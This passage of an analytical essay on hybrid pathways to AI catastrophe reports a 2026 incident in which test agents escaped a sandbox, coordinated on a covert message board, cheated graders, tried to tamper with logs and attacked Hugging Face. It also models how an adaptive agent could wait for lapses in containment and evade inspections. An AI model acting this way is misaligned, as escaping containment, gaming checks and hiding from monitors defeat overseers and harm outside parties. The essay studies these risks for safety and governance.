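A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed the service, which went down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the routes they knew about and set up a clean copy, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

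OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. But at least two groups of staff had already come across the board, the team in May and the responders in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the technical report, covers the observation in May but not the alert of 27 June. Someone reading only the post could easily conclude that the company's security responders had never heard of the board.

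By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. On 10 July they got into other people's Hugging Face accounts, and from 11 to 13 July they moved through the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

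Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer the next day to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

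On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every run of the models in that family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more.

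### Where the dates conflict

Some accounts differ because they count different events as the start. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff traced the incident back to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The technical report lists a file that agents wrote on 20 April, a failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May and the first message on 12 May. OpenAI dates the July escape to the 8th, but the first action Hugging Face recovered was from the 9th, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A Reuters timeline, summarised in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, also begins on the 9th. In that timeline the companies did not communicate until about 20 July, which leaves out OpenAI's enquiry as a customer.

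Two discrepancies affect how much blame the staff deserve. OpenAI dates the internal team's observation only to late May, while Nguyen and colleagues date it to 26 May, the day agents first got onto the internet. Nguyen and colleagues also mention the 70,000 messages in their entry for 27 June. But Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation (2026) covers 7 to 13 July, after the restart, so the figure doesn't show how busy the board was when staff let the test continue in June.

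### What employees had told executives

Two employees had warned top executives months before the incident, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails that the reporters saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

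According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster.

Although large companies receive many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true, this one was unusually specific, and OpenAI has since confirmed its main point. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests.

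In October, three former employees said OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Both could be true, since an employee might share confidential information to raise a real concern.

### OpenAI's explanation: behaviour that training rewarded

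OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour misaligned and attributes part of it to its own training. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward if a grader judges its result a success, and the reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did. One agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

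Impossible tasks seem to have made the cheating worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

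Independent evidence supports much of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. However, OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, and the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

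The incident's fit with agent-centred accounts of catastrophe is less clear. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. But the agents aimed to trick the scorer, which nobody had intended, and some dropped their own tasks to collect access and information for the group. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. Others refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical".

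### The other explanation: ordinary failures of management

Nguyen and colleagues think that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" help OpenAI avoid responsibility. They describe the incident as conventional failures of safeguards, for which regulators can hold a company accountable. They count 64 days between the first observation and the last shutdown, and say managers could have stopped the work at several points. They note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some tests, and see no evidence that the agents were beyond its control.

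In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) explains how competent people could have missed what was happening. A researcher reading a transcript would have seen a model behaving oddly, a security analyst would have seen suspicious logins, and an engineer would have seen a service crash. Each problem called for a different response, and no one with the authority to stop the test saw all the findings together. Singh compares the restart to the normalization of deviance at NASA. An OpenAI employee lent this comparison some support by telling Booth that models had broken out before and that staff "always try to patch them".

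The best evidence for this reading is OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one but let the test continue.

In another experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI had left such protections out of the test partly to measure what the models could do without them. That was a sensible reason, but leaving them out meant the test needed closer monitoring than usual.

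### What each explanation leaves out

OpenAI's explanation covers why the agents looked for a way out, but not why the company kept testing them after staff had seen them get out, or why nobody was reading their reasoning. Even the faults in training resulted from decisions by people, who chose what to reward and gave the agents far more time to reason than customers' agents get.

Nguyen and colleagues can't explain what happened after 5 July without referring to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did respond to a warning that day, repairing the service and tightening access. This would probably have been enough for an ordinary software fault, but the agents found another route within days. Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", which may be true but doesn't identify the decisions that need to change. Researchers had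 to study what the models did and wrote to learn that training had rewarded breaking in.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's management therefore can't be the whole explanation. Current training methods may produce this behaviour at any company, or all three companies may be neglecting the same precautions because they compete with one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, blamed OpenAI for both poor security and careless training that left its models inclined to behave dangerously.

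### Removing one cause at a time

If the agents had reported impossible tasks as impossible, as OpenAI wanted, there would have been no message board, no alerts and no attack. But OpenAI would still have had a test environment with undiscovered flaws, monitors that did not cover its riskiest tests and no clear rule about who could stop a run. It might have gone on for years without an accident, or a later model might have found the same flaws.

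Now suppose the agents had behaved as they did, but OpenAI had responded to one of the warnings by stopping the runs for good. Some damage would already have occurred, and how much depends on the date:

| Date of the shutdown | What agents had already done |
|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and used exposed Hugging Face accounts |
| 27 June | Also gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI service |
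| 5 July | Also caused that service to fail |

OpenAI has no evidence that the use of Hugging Face accounts in May, in an unrelated research project, was connected to the attack in July. A shutdown on any of these dates would probably have prevented that attack, but it would not have changed what the models had learned, so the same thing could have happened in the next test.

The attack on Hugging Face therefore needed both causes, which makes it a small example of a hybrid pathway. Without the unwanted behaviour there would have been no incident, and the missed warnings allowed a problem inside one company to become a break-in at another. Companies have reason to work on how they respond to warnings as well as on the behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable model won't cheat, but a company can decide now who has the authority to stop a test.

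### Pauses, safety cases and outside evaluators

By late August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models with tools, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the incident. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, responders might have paused the runs by about 12:33 on 19 July, two hours before agents read the stored secrets, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and reached someone immediately.

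OpenAI soon had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) reports that the company also announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The new access shows that OpenAI had not solved containment, but the company responded more cautiously than in June, when staff let a test continue after a similar discovery.

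OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone must review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

Anthropic slowed down too, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that the company had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three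 days. Even a short delay can be useful if the company uses it to fix a specific problem.

Singh argues that outside evaluators need enough time to check the evidence and permission to examine a company's decisions. METR had neither in August. It also acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations had influenced some of its wording and redactions, although it stood by its main conclusions.

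The newer agreements go further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each also works within an agreed scope, so it could still be unable to ask who approved a restart and why.

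The technical changes look like real learning, because they are expensive and address things that went wrong, such as unmonitored tests and slow shutdowns. OpenAI's openness is harder to judge. Booth notes that the state laws on reporting AI incidents apply only to much greater harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret. It had more choice about whether to disclose the alert of 27 June, which it included in the technical report.

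There is less evidence that OpenAI has changed how it treats people who want to slow down. A company that writes its own safety cases may come to treat them as paperwork, much as NASA's reviews became a way to justify the next flight. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI missing a launch date because an employee objected, without the employee's career suffering. An outside evaluator could look for this by reading the records of decisions to restart tests and interviewing the people who argued against restarting.

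## How weakened institutions make misaligned AI more dangerous

A hybrid pathway to catastrophe combines a weakened institution with a misaligned AI system, as the attack on Hugging Face did on a small scale. The second half of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a much larger one. In the first half, people slowly lose influence to AI systems that pursue measurable goals. In the second, a society that already depends on such systems suffers a shock, and the systems fail together.

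### Christiano's sudden failure, step by step

The first stage of the story is training, and it depends entirely on what goals the AI acquires. Developers search through a huge number of possible AI systems and keep those that score well. Some of these may seek influence, and they would score well because systems that do their jobs well tend to be given more to do. Christiano does not know how common such systems would be. They could be common because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, and few possible goals match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything from seeking influence.

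Companies and governments then put the systems to work. Because the systems are useful and look harmless, the danger now depends mostly on how institutions decide what to automate and how closely to check it. Checking is hard because a company that gives more authority to systems that seem well behaved rewards them for seeming well behaved. Christiano calls attempts to weed out influence-seekers "immune systems", and argues that they rely on the overseer understanding something that the influence-seeker doesn't. If people need AI to do the checking, that AI may have the same fault. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people now often have to understand an AI system quite well to deploy it, but will probably automate this work too.

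Sometimes a system fails openly. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a policing system starts seizing property and resists being shut down. People know there is a danger but can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning. NASA had a similar problem with the shuttle, because 24 safe flights gave managers little evidence about whether the next would be safe.

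Society could eventually become unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. This can happen without any AI intending it, through ordinary decisions to save money and let manual alternatives lapse. Before that point, an influence-seeking system has reason to behave well because people can replace it if it misbehaves. After that, it may do better by securing a position that would survive a collapse.

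The shock might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, which creates conditions that weren't in other systems' training, so more of them fail. Frightened people make mistakes as well. As it happens, this might look much like one of Perrow's normal accidents. But afterwards, powerful influence-seeking systems are still running, and people probably can't get rid of them.

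AI goals therefore matter most at the beginning and end of the scenario. They explain why survivors could not simply rebuild, which the accumulation scenario does not explain. Institutions explain how the AI systems got so much authority and why one shock could spread so far.

The weakest step in the argument is that many systems turn on people at once. A system that did so alone would probably be caught, so each has reason to act only if it expects others to act too, like a depositor deciding whether to join a bank run. A war or a blackout could serve as a signal without the systems communicating, but they would all have to interpret it correctly. If most of the systems broke down instead, that would explain the collapse, but it wouldn't stop people from replacing them.

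*What failure looks like* also describes a version of failure without a visible disaster, in which police forces, ministries and armies become so automated that leaders one day give an order and nothing happens. One commenter worried that the essay's wording led people to imagine a future without robot armies. By that point any effective army would consist of machines, so people could not win back control by force.

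### Four hybrid pathways

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, sets a useful standard for stories like this. It treats the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic way to recover as separate steps that each need their own evidence. It also notes that organisational failure can enable other dangers, for example when weak permissions give an AI system more access than it needs. Four pathways of this kind stand out, and Christiano's story contains elements of all of them.

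Weak safety review can let a company release a flawed system. Testers may miss a dangerous ability, notice it but misjudge its importance, or report it accurately and be overruled. Better tests would help with the first problem but not the last, which is closer to what happened at Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch. Anyone who blames a disaster on weak review has to show that a better review could have found the flaw with methods available at the time, and that the system tended to use its dangerous ability, since a model that can break into a network may never try. A review of the model alone may reveal little about what it will do once a customer connects it to email and a bank account.

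Delegation can be dangerous even if the original review was sound. A benefits agency without trained assessors, for example, might be unable to switch off its software without stopping payments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this as losing effective control while keeping formal authority. Any remaining reviewers need usable evidence, enough time, the authority to refuse and a way to change the outcome. Even then, automation bias may lead them to approve a bad payment. Robodebt caused harm through software that had no goals of its own. In the hybrid version, a misaligned system also exploits the lack of scrutiny, perhaps by paying for extra computers to run copies of itself. The crucial evidence would be that officials could no longer take the work back, not just that they had stopped doing it.

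A crisis can have a similar effect much faster. Ministers dealing with a war or a long blackout have little time to investigate an AI system that is behaving oddly, and may hand it more decisions to save time. A country may still have engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they are needed, because communications are down or nobody knows who is in charge. Bales's polycrisis model includes this danger. But a crisis could also make people more careful. A government that feared sabotage might disconnect systems it would have tolerated in peacetime, though it would find this hardest with systems running the emergency response.

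A misaligned AI can also weaken the institution that oversees it. An agent that alters logs or gives inspectors misleading summaries makes the next failure harder to catch, as OpenAI's agents might have done if they had succeeded in tampering with logs. Inspectors could limit the damage by keeping a separate copy that the agent couldn't reach. Trust is harder to restore than records, since officials who know that some of their records are false may ignore a true warning or waste days checking a false one. Corrupted records don't prove that an agent is misaligned, because an AI can also corrupt them by mistake.

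These pathways may lead to a catastrophe from which society recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps the two outcomes apart with an identity from probability theory, which in words is:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given a catastrophe) + P(existential catastrophe without an earlier catastrophe)

Christiano's sudden collapse belongs in the first term, and the version in which machines quietly ignore orders belongs in the second. The analysis contains no estimates of its own, so the figures here are only an illustration. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and one catastrophe in 20 is permanent, the first term is 0.1%. If misaligned systems survived and obstructed rebuilding, so that half of catastrophes became permanent, the first term would rise to 1% without catastrophes becoming more frequent.

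### How eroded safeguards multiply a risk

Suppose an AI system has a dangerous flaw with probability 0.1. Inspectors fail to detect such a flaw with probability 0.1, and if they miss it, containment fails with probability 0.1. If these failures are independent, the probability of serious harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

If an AI has a 0.1 probability of a flaw, and budget cuts and rushed schedules raise the failure rates of detection and containment from 0.1 to 0.4 each, the risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 in 1,000. The AI is unchanged and each safeguard fails only four times as often, but the risk is 16 times as high. Restoring one safeguard would reduce it to 4 in 1,000. To get back to 1 in 1,000 by improving the AI alone, developers would have to cut the probability of a flaw from 1 in 10 to 1 in 160.

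This calculation treats the flaw like a crack in a pipe, which gives way without regard to who is on duty. A misaligned agent may be able to choose its moment. Suppose containment lapses on one day in ten, at random. A fault that strikes on a random day has a 10% chance of meeting a lapse. An agent that can recognise a lapse and wait up to 30 days for one has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰). With eroded institutions, where containment lapses on four days in ten, it is almost certain to find one. An even more capable agent might evade every inspection as well. The number of harmful outcomes per 1,000 systems would then be roughly:

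| | Sound institutions | Eroded institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault that strikes at random** | 1 | 16 |
| **Agent that waits for a lapse in containment** | 10 | 40 |
| **Agent that also evades every inspection** | 100 | 100 |

In the nuclear warning systems, safeguards could fail together because they shared a component. An adaptive agent can also defeat safeguards that have no components in common, because it looks for a moment or route that gets past them all. Measuring how safeguards handle random faults will therefore overstate how well they work against such an agent.

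Waiting is also risky for the agent. If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering it at the end of each day it waited, its chance of reaching a lapse under sound institutions would fall from 96% to about 68%. This is a good reason to keep inspecting a system after its release.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests separately measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while there is still time to act, and how often they stop it once they have detected it. To get realistic figures, testers could have a capable model choose when to act and try to hide what it is doing.

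### Handing AI research to AI

Some of the best current evidence on delegation comes from AI laboratories, where a misaligned system would also first appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents had improved, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them.

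In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking this work would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of it. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Teams that made this trade would have fewer people to check a larger amount of work.

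Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A laboratory is therefore likely to automate the checks first. The checks are for confirming that a training run is working rather than for finding unwanted goals, but a person doing them might notice something odd that nobody had told an agent to look for.

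Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people still set priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. But OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now did that work. This small change was probably sensible, though it also gave colleagues one less chance to hear about each other's strange results, and an oversight team might never notice the loss.

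Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so an error or bias in Claude could distort the company's estimate of how much it relies on the model.

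None of these figures shows that people have lost control of the research. They would be more informative alongside data on how often someone reads an agent's work before it takes effect, and how long a team would need to resume the work without agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what the agents could do. It assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing about it. METR published this assessment before the attack on Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so overseers may have less reasoning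 to check in future.

### Would sound institutions be enough?

An agent-centred critic could point to the bottom row of the table. If an agent can evade every inspection and defeat every form of containment, good institutions make no difference once it is running. Christiano's argument about immune systems supports this, because oversight fails when the overseer no longer understands more than the agent does.

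The critic is right about such an agent, but institutions influence whether anyone builds it and what it can access when it starts running. They also matter more against the weaker agents that will probably come first. In the table, sound institutions reduce the risk from a random fault to a sixteenth and the risk from a patient agent to a quarter, but do nothing against the most capable agent. While inspections and containment still work, they give developers time to learn how to prevent dangerous flaws or to decide not to train the next model.

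Even a careful laboratory could build a misaligned agent, because it might discover a new kind of flaw only after training a system that has it. *What failure looks like* considers it possible, though less likely, that influence-seeking would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it. A sociologist might object that sound institutions would never build a misaligned agent, so misalignment is only a symptom of bad management. This is plausible for flaws that people know about. But if a sound institution is defined as one that never builds a misaligned agent, the objection is true by definition and doesn't help a laboratory decide what to do differently.

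A careful company also can't make its competitors careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed better safeguards over time, but notes that institutions can improve and still fall behind the technology. Even if careful developers everywhere reduced the probability of a dangerous flaw from 0.1 to 0.02, an agent that could evade every safeguard would cause harm in 20 cases per 1,000, more than the 16 per 1,000 that random faults cause when institutions are eroded.

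## What the cases share and whether the two explanations compete

Six of the cases in this table happened, and the last three are scenarios.

| Case | Mechanism | Worst harm | What stopped it | Reversible? | Unwanted AI goals needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | Several failures interacted in a way operators could not follow | Partial meltdown, with no detected effects on health | A backup valve | Not for the reactor | No |
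| **Nuclear false alarms, 1979–83** | Test software, a chip and sunlight imitated attacks | Forces prepared for war | Independent sensors and sceptical officers | Yes | No |
| **Challenger, 1986** | Managers came to accept damaged seals | Seven deaths | Nothing | No | No |
| **Flash Crash, 2010** | Trading programs reacted to one another | A brief collapse in prices | A five-second pause and new buyers | Mostly | No |
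| **Robodebt, 2015–19** | A government automated an unlawful calculation | At least A$1.763 billion in false debts, and deaths connected to them | Two court cases | The money, mostly | No |
| **OpenAI–Hugging Face, 2026** | Training rewarded cheating, and staff let tests continue | A break-in at another company | OpenAI shut down the runs | Partly | Unwanted behaviour, yes; lasting goals, unclear |
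| **Gradual disempowerment** | Institutions stop needing people | Permanent loss of influence, perhaps extinction | Nothing | Disputed | No |
| **Accumulation** | Many harms weaken society until a shock | Permanent collapse | Nothing | Disputed | No |
| **Christiano's sudden failure** | Automated systems fail together, and some seek influence | Permanent loss of control | Nothing | No | Yes |

The last column means little for the first five cases, because none of the technology involved could have had goals of its own. Those cases show that organisations can do serious harm without a misaligned AI, but they are not evidence about how much harm a misaligned AI would do.

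### The common pattern and its exceptions

In most of the recorded cases, people took steps that seemed reasonable to them at the time. NASA's early decisions about the O-rings fit this description, as do the rules that each trading firm gave its software in 2010. Robodebt fits less well, since government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

The systems also had little slack. Robodebt removed the staff who used to check each file, and the fast traders of 2010 were never willing to hold many contracts. Warnings often came from people who could not act on them, such as Thiokol's engineers, the Australian tribunal and the OpenAI employees who wrote to executives. The nuclear alarms are the exception, because the officers who doubted their screens could wait. But these features are also common in organisations that never have a disaster, so they are poor predictors of one.

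Comparing what ended the harm is more useful. Perrow credits someone who had just arrived at Three Mile Island with closing the valve. Separate sensors showed that the reported missile attacks were false. An exchange interrupted the Flash Crash, and the Federal Court ended Robodebt. In each of these cases, the correction came from someone or something outside the process that had gone wrong. The scenarios are much worse partly because they remove that outside help. In them, courts and ministries no longer depend on people, no region is left to send aid, or the surviving AI systems obstruct repairs.

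The accidents unfolded in minutes and the drifts over years, though a drift can end in an accident. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, but its managers had spent more than four years getting used to damaged seals. A failure that takes minutes needs a safeguard, such as the exchange's pause, that works before anyone understands the problem. During a drift, some people usually understand the problem but struggle to get others to act.

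### Can both kinds of cause contribute?

People who call the choice between agent-centred and sociotechnical accounts a false dichotomy could mean any of four things: that both kinds of cause contribute, that the accounts describe one process at different levels, that they imply the same remedies, or that the same people are responsible under either account.

Both kinds of cause can contribute to a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face required both the agents' cheating and OpenAI's decision to keep testing. Removing either would probably have prevented the whole attack, so each could be held responsible for all of the harm, and dividing it into shares makes little sense. Evidence that OpenAI managed the test badly is therefore not evidence that its models behaved well, or vice versa.

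### One process at two levels

Critch thinks the two accounts are compatible. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares them to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other. In the production web story, one could say that many AI systems together destroyed humanity, or that competitive pressure gradually pushed people out of the economy and then drove them to extinction.

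Critch also imagines a "flash war" between two countries that have each promised to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version, a warning system malfunctions and retaliates automatically. In the other, it gives false information to a team of people, who retaliate as instructed. Everyone dies in both versions, and both depend on the same policy of meeting threats with threats.

Past false alarms give reason to doubt that the two versions are equally likely to end in war. Officers received data showing a massive attack and waited, so it mattered a great deal who was carrying out that step.

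The comparison with chemistry and biology fails when it comes to prevention. A chemist and a biologist should expect the same result from a given drug, but Critch's claim that a process is robust implies that replacing the AI systems with better-behaved ones would change little, while an agent-centred account implies that it could prevent the catastrophe. The two accounts can give compatible descriptions of the same event and still make conflicting predictions about how to prevent it.

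Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, commented as tkgilbert that it applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular firms that fill them. This condition is plausible for a market with thousands of firms, but less so for the development of the most capable AI, where one company's decision to pause or continue can matter.

### Where the remedies differ

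An agent-centred account suggests giving AI systems strong preferences against harming or marginalising people. Critch's alternative is to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate more. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. Because money and attention are limited, a laboratory should start where it can reduce the risk most for the money, even if another cause seems more fundamental.

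In practice, researchers tend to specialise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to respond. It excludes them because a single technical solution is unlikely. This is a sensible division of labour if somebody else is working on structural risks. But the definition fits Robodebt much better than the Flash Crash, which was also unintended but left almost no time to respond.

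Some remedies help on either account. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that easing races between companies or states should help because such races increase every kind of risk. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists more remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with people who expect a much faster and more dangerous transition. Both sides agree that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also support independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

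Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment of more capable systems as helpful alongside other controls, but their co-authors expect those other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential. The choice between the accounts therefore matters less for what a company should do this year than for what it should do before building a far more capable system.

Work on AI also borrows methods from the study of accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies techniques from Leveson's field to AI, although its case studies concern control systems with an AI component and not a general loss of control over frontier AI. METR wants independent investigations, similar to accident investigations, to find the root causes of agents' misbehaviour and establish which safeguards were active as well as which models were involved.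 According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### Who is responsible?

OpenAI wrote that its models, "operating under reduced safeguards", took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI mentioned both kinds of cause in that sentence but did not say who reduced the safeguards.

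Sociotechnical accounts can also obscure individual responsibility. When Perrow wrote that the system caused the accident at Three Mile Island, he was defending operators against unfair blame, but an executive could use the same words to avoid deserved blame. Nobody could plausibly blame the Robodebt software's intentions, and investigators eventually named two officials who had misled others.

The accounts compete most directly over what people could have foreseen. OpenAI looks much more careless if staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and let testing continue in June than if the agents' behaviour surprised everyone. Both descriptions contain some truth, but a court or regulator has to decide how much weight to give each. Even a complete list of causes would not settle that decision, because it depends on what each person owed to others.

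### Agreement and disagreement over gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment comes from researchers who take extinction seriously, but it has a lot in common with the work of critics who don't expect extinction. Both groups study institutions, and neither group's explanation requires an AI that seeks power. Mowshowitz, who also fears faster and more dramatic failures, still considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem.

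*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which could suit both groups. For example, a farmer who controls his fields well and has a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence could be enough to cause that loss.

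They add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Robodebt's victims, for example, lost control of their household budgets, but Australians could still vote out the government. This helps explain why the two groups agree about the mechanism but disagree about the outcome. The critics have good evidence that people lose control at lower levels, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the highest level.

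Much of the remaining disagreement is about how capable AI will become. According to the essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI could do nearly all cognitive work. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if AI that could do virtually everything people can, faster and cheaper, arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. On that point, they and Kulveit and colleagues disagree more about the forecast than about how institutions work.

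Both sides of the Asterisk essay also expected that AI would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods until it could replace most workers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days. Long autonomous operation came earlier than either side had expected, though this doesn't show that AI can replace most workers.

The two groups also disagree about permanence. Critics tend to expect resistance and recovery, while Kulveit and colleagues think that people who are no longer needed may be unable to resist. Jedlička observes that another model of AI progress, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. That assumption excludes resistance, so the model can't show whether resistance would succeed.

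Finally, the two explanations rest on different kinds of evidence. Accident researchers work from records of past failures. The argument for gradual disempowerment relies more on incentives and trends, and one reader of Kulveit and colleagues on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical support. The chatbot study by Sharma and colleagues supplies some measurements. Among conversations that users had rated, signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs became noticeably more common from June 2025. But these measurements concern individuals, and an accident researcher would want to see an institution that tried to take work back from AI and could not.

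### Can aligned systems do harm together?

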